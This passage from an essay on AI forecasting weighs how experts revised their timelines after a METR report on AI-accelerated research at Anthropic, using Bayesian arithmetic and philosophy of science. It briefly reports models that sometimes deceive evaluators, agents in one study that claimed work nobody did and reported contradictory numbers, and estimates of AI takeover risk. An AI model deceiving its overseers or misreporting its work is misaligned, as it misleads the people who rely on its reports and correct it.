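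Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so seeing it might not settle the question for an outsider. METR also disclosed two pressures on its own judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

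### Contrary evidence from other laboratories

Google DeepMind had reported in October that AI was not significantly speeding up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

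Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because if new ideas get harder to find, AI can do a growing share of the work while progress continues at the same pace. But his remark included no number to set against the index behind the October finding, so it deserves little weight until DeepMind shows that the index has started rising faster.

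OpenAI's evidence came from a study in which it asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. That is a lot to give up for software, but far less than we would expect if AI had made each researcher ten times faster.

None of this contradicts METR directly, because METR studied only Anthropic. Anthropic may have been ahead of its rivals in using AI for research. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, though METR offered others, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The evidence from OpenAI and DeepMind counts more against the claim that AI is about to automate AI research everywhere, since two of the three leading laboratories reported much milder results.

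### People who moved towards earlier dates

Cotra called the METR report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. The later dispute depends on the steps in her argument.

A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the algorithms. METR had found that training compute was growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must have caused all of the acceleration. If algorithms had previously supplied half of the progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three.

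Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the rate of progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then allowed for ideas getting harder to find and estimated that it would take perhaps ten times the labour.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported in October, but two such rough numbers can easily be close by chance. The staff had answered informal Slack polls with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and Cotra called her own figure very uncertain. Her calculation also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend, but METR had ruled out a faster rise only in compute for training.

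The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the larger changes to his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but that he now expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He had been changing his mind for three months, so METR's report can explain only part of the change. The rest came from AI's results in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem, and from the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic had reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

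For a year and a half, Patel had been one of the main people arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job held back its usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said he still believed this and granted that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he said he no longer inferred that this weakness would delay superintelligence, because he had come to think that AI research, like mathematics, offers plenty of results that a machine can check.

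He also looked for evidence on a weak point in his new view. One critic objected that much of AI progress comes from choosing good data and good measures of success, which is harder to automate than improving a score. Patel described a study that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. He and a student at Princeton had spent tens of thousands of dollars or more on computing for it. Data explained more of the progress than design did, which supports the critic. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The study covered only published datasets and the first stage of training, so it doesn't answer the whole objection.

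Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, interview published 16 November 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that period nearer to 10% than to 1%. He described a shift from a hypothetical risk "at some point in the future" to a severe one within 6 to 12 months. To measure how much his odds have changed, a reader would need an earlier estimate from him for the same milestone and the same twelve-month window.

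Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, but he had recently joined OpenAI's board, so he may know things that other readers of the METR report don't.

Tom Davidson, whose earlier report for Open Philanthropy estimated when AGI would arrive, separated two conclusions that others ran together. One was that AI will soon automate AI research. The other was that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He moved a lot on the first and moderately on the second, because the second depends on a loop with three links:

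- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thought this link much stronger than he had before.
- More labour adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments gets in the way. He moved slightly here.
- More effort produces more capable AI. He moved a little here too.

Sceptics who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour still have to explain why progress sped up. If it sped up because each unit of effort now achieves more, then the third link in the loop is stronger than they thought, which also favours an intelligence explosion.

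On 12 November, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the evidence "rules out" the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. In a second version six days later, he wrote only that it "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". He also added an exception to the argument about sceptics, for the case in which hiring or compute for experiments had sped up too. His overall conclusion stayed the same, but the corrections all weakened his case for it. Someone mainly trying to defend an alarming conclusion would have had little reason to make them.

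Other admissions of error are harder to evaluate. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The value of the admission in the headline depends on what the speaker had predicted, how confidently, and what forecast replaced it. People who raised their estimate from 5% to 10% or from 5% to 60% could all say they had been seriously wrong.

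### People who resisted

The writer Ramez Naam thought forecasters were relying on the wrong measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on benchmarks with the equivalent length in real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave a length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, an extrapolation for the best models on 1 September gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

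Those gaps are enormous, but the figures partly measure different things. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while a researcher may give an agent a vague task, or one that nobody could do. Naam addressed the problem of impossible tasks in an addendum. A figure can also be low and still rise quickly, and METR's finding was about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

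Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hadn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI had. He called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expected its pace of progress to double soon. He is right that the burden falls on Anthropic here, but without more of its data, his figures can't show whether Anthropic had pulled ahead, the possibility METR's report raised.

Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the opposite direction from most people. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he was "less and less comfortable" with that position. He argued against the idea that AI had caused most of the acceleration, and he also doubted that automated research would lead straight to superintelligence.

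Tadepalli's first objection was to the assumption about compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if such compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have been foolish not to buy more, since productive researchers have more experiments worth running. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, posted on 28 November 2026, he calculated that allowing for the extra compute cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

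That argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders can't see what it did. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still indirectly responsible for the result. But forecasters still need to know whether AI sped up the work directly or by prompting more spending on compute. A company can't keep raising that spending ever faster, so an acceleration that depends on it is less likely to reinforce itself.

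Tadepalli's second target was the size of the speed-up in labour. His explainer had used a figure of 7, and he now worked out what it would mean. Greenblatt's model makes progress on algorithms proportional to:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A sevenfold rise in labour multiplies progress by about 2.9. Cutting compute for experiments by 91% would cancel out that gain, so Anthropic should be willing to lose that much rather than lose its AI. By a similar calculation, it should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers to keep it. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic's researchers would reject both conclusions.

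OpenAI's researchers had in effect answered the question. In this model, losing 30% of compute reduces progress by about 15%, and labour would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. Tadepalli also got about 1.3 from the answers about headcount. He may have overstated the contrast with 7, since OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI. But even if GPT-5.2 alone had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be only about 2.

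He also cited Google DeepMind's return to the front rank, asking how a company with weaker internal models could have caught up if better ones were what kept a laboratory ahead. This is suggestive at most, because DeepMind may have had other advantages, such as the extra compute it credited for Argon.

Tadepalli changed his mind only partly because of new evidence. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's new models were new to him, but he could have worked out the consequences of a sevenfold speed-up when he wrote his explainer, which took him eight hours, and METR had never ruled out a rise in compute for experiments. He said openly that both new evidence and time to reflect had changed his view. His revision therefore partly corrected his own mistake, and the case for trusting it rests on arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

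### How far the report should move a forecast

Suppose a reader divides the possibilities between a fast-progress model, in which AI is already strongly accelerating AI research, and a slower model. She gives the fast model a 10% chance. She thinks a finding like METR's had a 40% chance of appearing if the fast model is right and a 4% chance if the slower model is right. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, and her probability for the fast model rises to about 53%.

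The strategist's shift of 43 percentage points follows exactly from probabilities she could have written down in October, though it looks extreme from outside. Anyone who calls it an overreaction has to dispute her 10% prior or one of her two likelihoods, 40% and 4%.

The redactions give her a reason to dispute the last two. METR might have misread the redacted evidence, or Anthropic's benchmarks might have given a misleading picture of progress. Suppose that, given an error of this kind, a finding like METR's had a 20% chance of appearing whichever model is right. The finding wouldn't favor either model in that case, so the reader has to average over the cases with and without such an error. If she is 70% confident in the assessment, the chance of the finding is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34% on the fast model and 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8% on the rival. The likelihood ratio drops from 10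 to about 3.9.

| Trust in the assessment | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the fast model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 53% |
| 90% | 6.8 | 43% |
| 70% | 3.9 | 30% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 22% |

The finding was strong evidence because it was so unlikely under the rival model, but even a small chance of error makes it much more likely under that model and so weakens the evidence considerably. Two honest readers who both began at 10% could therefore end at 22% and 43% just because they trusted METR and Anthropic to different degrees. Anthropic could have brought them closer together by publishing more of the evidence.

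Readers can use the same arithmetic to check Tadepalli's charge that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". He pointed to readers who posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill. Suppose a reader gives the fast model a 53% chance of being right, and thinks OpenAI's survey results were half as likely under that model as under its rival. She should then lower her estimate to about 36%. If she is inclined to ignore the survey because it comes from one company and relies on what staff say about themselves, she should remember that Anthropic's Slack polls had the same faults. A sceptic who trusts OpenAI's survey and dismisses everything from Anthropic makes the same mistake in reverse.

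### Late updates and overreactions

Mowshowitz, who had made only minor changes to his own views, thought that many of the others were "fixing their failure to update previously". Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Other evidence suggested that people had underestimated AI progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected less progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that what company leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to eighteen months.

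If Mowshowitz is right, a small move in November could be a sign of better forecasting. Suppose a second reader also began at 10% but went to 30% in September because of what the companies had published, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If METR's report mostly confirmed the same facts, and the evidence as a whole deserves a ratio of 10, she should apply a ratio of only about 2.6 in November. That takes her from 30% to 53%, where the first reader also ends, but her November move is about half as large. Anyone who compared only their November posts would think the first reader was more open to evidence.

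But the slower readers had some excuse for doubting claims of rapid progress from companies with a stake in them. METR's access reduced that doubt, though Anthropic still supplied the data. Anthropic's public statements had also been less alarming than its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the company had passed that figure. One of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

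The difference between "not yet 2" and "possibly 2" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy included a doubling in its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who relied on the August wording were therefore not simply ignoring evidence.

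Mowshowitz also worried about the opposite error. He thought some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Social pressure could cause this error, since someone whose colleagues have all announced shorter timelines may feel slow for keeping her own. Readers can't judge whether this happened from how much a person's view changed. Patel's view changed a lot, but he stated his old view and explained which step in his reasoning had failed. If he had only reported how shaken he was, readers could not have known whether his reasoning had changed or just his mood.

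Greenblatt had guarded against both errors in April by saying what would change his mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would value its AI as much as having its technical staff work four times as fast. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had. Cotra's arithmetic implies that Anthropic passed that level by October, while OpenAI's survey suggests that OpenAI was far below it. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by asking its researchers how much compute or how many colleagues they would give up to keep their AI, and publishing the answers.

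## When keeping a core premise is reasonable

The AI 2027 team changed its forecast dates three times in 2026 but kept its belief that AI will improve itself quickly once it automates research. Many other strategists have also kept a premise while changing the rest of their views. Scientists often do this too and sometimes turn out to be right, even though it can look like stubbornness. Philosophers of science have studied for more than a century when it is reasonable.

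### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the mistake

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A physicist who runs an experiment also relies on other theories and on assumptions about her instruments. If the result contradicts her prediction, she learns only that the hypothesis or something else she relied on is mistaken. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this to all knowledge in 1951, arguing that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

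Write T for a core premise, A₁ and A₂ for auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted event:

T and A₁ and A₂ together imply O.
O does not happen.
Therefore at least one of T, A₁ and A₂ is false.

Suppose a forecaster's premise is that AI will automate AI research soon after it automates coding. To predict automated research by 2027, she also assumes that computing power will keep growing and that benchmark scores track real research skill. If 2027 passes without automated research, a critic will blame the premise and she will blame her assumption about benchmarks, and both explanations are logically consistent with the failed prediction.

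The psychologist Paul Meehl (2003) described a further gap, between a statistical hypothesis and the theory it is meant to test. The statistician's concern is the earlier step, from observations to the hypothesis, and confidence intervals cover only that step. We therefore can't use METR's interval for Anthropic's pace to judge whether faster progress at one company will lead to an intelligence explosion.

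When a prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the beliefs behind it is false, but probability can help show which one is more likely to be false. Suppose a strategist is 90% sure of her premise and 60% sure of the assumption that links it to a date. Suppose also that the two are independent and that the predicted event happens on time if and only if both are true. If the date passes without the event, her confidence should fall to 78% in the premise and 13% in the assumption, so she is right to blame the assumption.

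She then replaces it with a new one, which she is also 60% sure of, and sets a new date. If that date and later ones also pass, her confidence in the premise should fall as follows.

| Missed dates | Confidence in the premise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 19% |

Each miss multiplies the odds on the premise by 0.4, the chance that a new assumption is wrong. After each of the first two misses, the latest assumption is more likely to be wrong than the premise, but after the third, the premise is slightly more likely to be wrong. Someone who blames the assumption every time can therefore give a plausible excuse after each miss and still end up defending a premise she should have dropped. The numbers are invented, and real assumptions are rarely independent, but a reader who judges each excuse separately will miss how much the excuses together weaken the case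 for the premise.

### Lakatos and Meehl on when to defend a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to say what would refute their theories. Imre Lakatos accepted that this was not enough, conceding that logic alone can't refute theories about causes (Rubin, 2025). He instead judged a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. Its supporters protect a hard core of premises and change the auxiliary assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain results that people already know.

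When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's defences of Newton's theory were reasonable because they gave astronomers a specific place to look, but continuing to believe in Vulcan after decades of failed searches was less reasonable.

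Paul Feyerabend pointed out that a degenerating programme can recover, so Lakatos's distinction can't be used to decide when to give one up. Meehl partly addressed this problem by considering what a theory had achieved before it got into trouble. In a 1990 paper excerpted in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), he wrote that defending a theory in Lakatos's way is rational only if the theory "already has money in the bank, an impressive track record". He offered this as friendly advice rather than a strict rule.

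A theory gets this credit when it correctly predicts something that would be what Meehl called a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false. The success of such a prediction has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. Marcus's many safe predictions for 2025 gave him little of this credit because they were likely to come true whether or not his views were right.

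The credit a theory has earned doesn't excuse every kind of defence. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes Meehl's warning against three kinds of ad hoc adjustment, a classification he took from Lakatos. An adjustment is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if it predicts something new that fails to appear, or if it doesn't fit the spirit of the theory it is meant to save.

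It also matters whether an explanation came before or after the events it explains. *The paradox of predictivism* describes an heir choosing between two financial advisers. Both have a detailed account of how investments moved over the past five years, but one gave his before the period began and the other gave his afterwards. Most of us would hire the first, even if both accounts fit the figures equally well, because he couldn't have adjusted his to match them.

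Successful predictions also support mainly a strategist's views on the same subject. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "eerily accurate", but said that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way, as he had conceded. Their praise is valuable evidence of his technical record because they are his opponents. If he misses a date, that record gives him some justification for defending his view of how AI develops, but much less for defending a view of how society will respond.

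Whether AI strategists are reasonable to keep a core premise depends on whether their adjusted view predicted anything new and whether the premise ever faced a test it could have failed. If they can name an observation that would count against the premise but has had no chance to occur, the premise is not yet testable. If relevant evidence is available and they explain away only the unwelcome part, they are shielding the premise. Some premises perform neither well enough nor badly enough to settle the question. Meehl complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that weak theories in psychology were seldom refuted or confirmed and tended to fade as people lost interest.

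### Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that institutions limit how quickly AI changes society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view nineteen months later in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while launching a research organisation.

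| | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What limits AI's effects | The speed of adoption, over decades | Human and organisational change, more than capabilities |
| Capabilities | Speed limits at each stage; no fast takeoff | Likely to keep improving quickly |
| AI that improves itself | Hardly discussed | First item on the research agenda |
| Policy | Keeping control needs no drastic intervention | Adapting needs "dramatic institutional change" |

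The premise in the top row is essentially the same, and the largest change is in the third row. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had attacked six theses in the original essay, including the idea that nobody should prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. A programme to give early warning of self-improving AI partly departs from that idea. A new co-author and a new purpose may explain part of the shift.

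Granting rapid capability gains was consistent with their earlier position, which is their best reply to anyone who calls it a retreat. In their September 2025 guide, before the gains of 2026, they wrote that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against them. They also told readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that this was a misunderstanding of it, which people who are only protecting a position don't usually do.

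The same guide acknowledges that the core of the thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and calls it a very weak claim. Such a claim is easy to keep, so being right about it earns little credit. The thesis also came with some riskier predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Either prediction could fail without refuting the core premise. Even if AI became a far better forecaster than any team, institutions could still take decades to make use of it.

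They came closer to making their core premise testable in November 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans. They concede that if people develop and deploy such a system within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is a real concession, but the test may be hard to apply, because they also treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and have argued that we might not know someone had built it even afterwards.

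Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI's results in mathematics during 2026, which included a Millennium Prize problem, cast doubt on that prediction. Whether it has already failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human direction "independently" allows, and the statement doesn't specify either.

The newest claim in the November 2026 essay is of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor's team had already tested this. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* story, reports that the team gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments and wrote plausible literature reviews, but it settled on hypotheses too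 early and left much of its time unused. The original papers' authors graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches.

Two other groups have since found much the same thing:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 135 follow-up papers on directions that scientists at US national laboratories supplied. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for claiming work that no one had done or for reporting numbers that contradicted the records.
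- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement.

These results are evidence of a chasm, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. They also do little to show which camp is right, because the AI 2027 team didn't expect AI to replace human researchers before 2027 and so would also have predicted failure in October 2026. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests through 2027, which would better distinguish the two views, particularly if each side stated in advance what scores it expected.

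Even a pass might not change Narayanan's view much. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for research automation, he accepted that agents might soon overcome their weaknesses in judgement and creativity, but argued that people would still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He cited software companies, many of which now use AI to write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. From this he predicted that automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would produce no discontinuity.

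That prediction goes beyond the near-tautology and is directly relevant to the premise, but the software example is weaker support than it seems. In the joint statement, the AI 2027 team also expected bottlenecks to limit the benefit of partial automation until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan also gave no figure for what would count as a discontinuity. METR later reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which he could fairly call an acceleration rather than a discontinuity. Without a stated threshold, he could say the same if they were improving three or four times as fast.

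One argument in his note could be used to protect the premise from evidence. He thinks researchers can see their own productivity rise but can't measure true scientific progress until much later. He applies this to science in general, and it may well be correct. But anyone who used it to dismiss every measured acceleration would make the premise untestable for as long as the measurement mattered. So far the premise has been partly tested and has not been refuted, and there is one stated way it could fail.

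### Yudkowsky and Soares: current methods would be fatal

To refute the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outright, someone would have to build superintelligence by something like current methods, and humanity would have to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent that experiment. It would be unfair to hold this against them, since nobody asks people who warn about nuclear war to test their claim.

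The thesis is also limited to AI "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", so it will still be true as worded if engineers learn much more and then build a safe superintelligence. The thesis would be more informative if it included a threshold for how much understanding is enough. One possible threshold is that researchers can predict from a model's internal workings, before running it, how it will behave in situations unlike its training.

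Yudkowsky and Soares have a serious reply to the many people who take the frequent cooperation of today's models as evidence against the thesis. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. A weak system has little to gain from rebelling, so we would see roughly the same cooperation now whether they are right or wrong. Their opponents Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, having agreed in the joint statement that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss.

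But the reply has to apply in both directions, because the book also cites strange behaviour in existing systems to support its account of what training produces. Suppose a reader thinks that tests would catch models deceiving people with 90% probability if the thesis is true and 60% if it is false. Catching them would then multiply the odds on the thesis by 1.5, and finding no deception would divide the odds by 4. Someone who counts the deception but dismisses its absence is protecting the premise, while someone who gives little weight to either is only waiting for a test. The actual record is mixed. Models often cooperate and sometimes deceive, so a careful reader should update only modestly.

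Meehl's rule gives little support for keeping the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. We can, but our confidence rests on thousands of games between strong and weak players, and nobody has watched a superintelligence deal with people. Their argument may still be sound, and governments don't need certainty to take precautions against extinction. But the argument is a weaker basis for near-certainty than a record of risky predictions would be.

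### David Sacks: rapid takeoff has failed

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks and other US officials said that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed. Sacks argued that the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels, whereas a rapid takeoff would require one model to improve itself and leave the others behind.

Sacks declared the matter settled too early, since neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner had predicted a takeoff before 2027. His evidence was about one of the auxiliary assumptions, and on that point he has a good case. Even the *AI 2027* team later concluded that the real leader was less far ahead than the one in its scenario. Google DeepMind's return to the top tier in 2026 also fits his view better than it fits a scenario in which the leader pulls away.

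After the gains of 2026, Sacks turned his attention to the people giving the warnings. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026). Sacks replied, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Two days later, Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reported that he had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". In October, according to Terzo's *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (2026), he rejected Bill Gates's warning that AI could kill a billion people and questioned whether any regulation could work.

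Sacks may be right about the panic, and the accusation about Coxon could be true whether AI research was speeding up or standing still, so it can't support the August 2025 verdict. He made all three remarks before METR's report, so he wasn't dodging its findings, but none of them contains a prediction that would distinguish his view from a rival's. President Trump's message to the United Nations that September also fits poorly with the claim that takeoff had failed. Sinha quotes him as saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A country can win a market without any takeoff, but a race that one side wins for good sounds much more like the theory Sacks had dismissed.

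Sacks's claim that no company will pull far ahead in AI can be tested safely, unlike the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, and testing can already begin. METR's report on Anthropic raises the possibility of a growing lead, though Anthropic's rivals reported milder effects from AI on their own research. Sacks's argument implies that a large and lasting lead would count against him, but he didn't specify its size or a date. He could say, for example, that he would reconsider if one company's best model stayed ahead of every rival's for a full year.

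## How money, advocacy and reputation affect revisions

Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, which the company denies, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly everyone who forecasts AI in public earns money or standing from it, so critics can make this accusation against almost any of them. It is useful only when the critic specifies which way the motive should push a forecast, and economists have found that the direction is less obvious than it seems.

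### Reputation as a motive

*Herd Behavior and Investment*, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), models two managers who decide in turn whether to make similar investments. Able managers tend to see the same informative signal, while the others see only noise. Nobody knows which managers are able. If both invest and lose, an employer may conclude that two able people saw the same misleading evidence, but a manager who loses alone looks incompetent. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when her own information points the other way. In a 2000 comment in the same journal, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen corrected part of the argument by showing that managers can herd even if able ones don't tend to see the same signal.

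AI forecasters may be similarly protected when they agree with their colleagues. If a forecaster says 2027 and is wrong, the miss will hurt her reputation less if most of her colleagues said 2027 too. This may partly explain why forecasters' dates moved together in 2025 and 2026.

Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) considers people who want to look like fast learners. Able people get better information and so have more reason to act on it, and a newcomer can imitate them by overreacting to new evidence. Years later, a large revision would suggest that her earlier information was poor, so she reacts too little. If the evidence justified moving a predicted date from 2035 to 2032, the newcomer might announce 2030 and the veteran 2034.

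In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that how an audience rewards forecasters determines whether they gain by moving towards the consensus or away from it. If the audience takes forecasts at face value and judges the forecaster's skill afterwards, she gains by shading her forecast towards the consensus. Once the audience allows for this, she no longer gains by shading, but she also can no longer convey everything she knows. In a contest that rewards only the winner, she gains by moving her forecast away from the consensus.

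Suppose ten forecasters all give AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, and everyone who names the right year shares the public's attention equally. Nine have said 2030. If the tenth also says 2030, she has a 40% chance of getting a tenth of the attention, or 4% on average. If she says 2027, she has a 15% chance of getting all of it, or 15% on average. She can therefore expect more attention if she names 2027, even though she thinks 2030 is more likely.

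Studies of working forecasters suggest that they face pressure both to stand out and to stay near the consensus. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, 1999) found that economic forecasters at independent firms, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts. This is the opposite of what Prendergast and Stole's model predicts for newcomers, probably because an employer could punish the analysts for being bold. An AI forecaster with a blog has no such employer and is more like the independent firms.

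### How audiences treat people who change their minds

The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) tested how people judge a leader who reverses a public position in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked more than a thousand American adults about a president responding to one country's invasion of another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. In a later experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president lost less support if he attributed his reversal to new information.

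*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies with 5,552 participants in all. Participants thought leaders who abandoned a moral stance were more hypocritical, and less worthy of support, than leaders who abandoned a practical one. This held even among participants who fully agreed with the new view.

These experiments used short descriptions of leaders, mostly politicians, and readers of forecasting blogs may be kinder to people who change their minds. Some readers thanked the AI 2027 team for explaining its later dates. But the results suggest that a campaigner who says halting AI is a moral duty would hurt his reputation more by changing his mind than a forecaster would by revising a median. His consistency is therefore weaker evidence that he still finds the case convincing, and a reversal would be stronger evidence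 that something had persuaded him.

### Who gains from which forecast

| Group | What brings in money or attention | Bias we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies raising capital | Investors' hopes of large, early returns | Early dates |
| Funds that invest in AI | Rising prices for what the fund owns | Early dates and heavy spending on AI |
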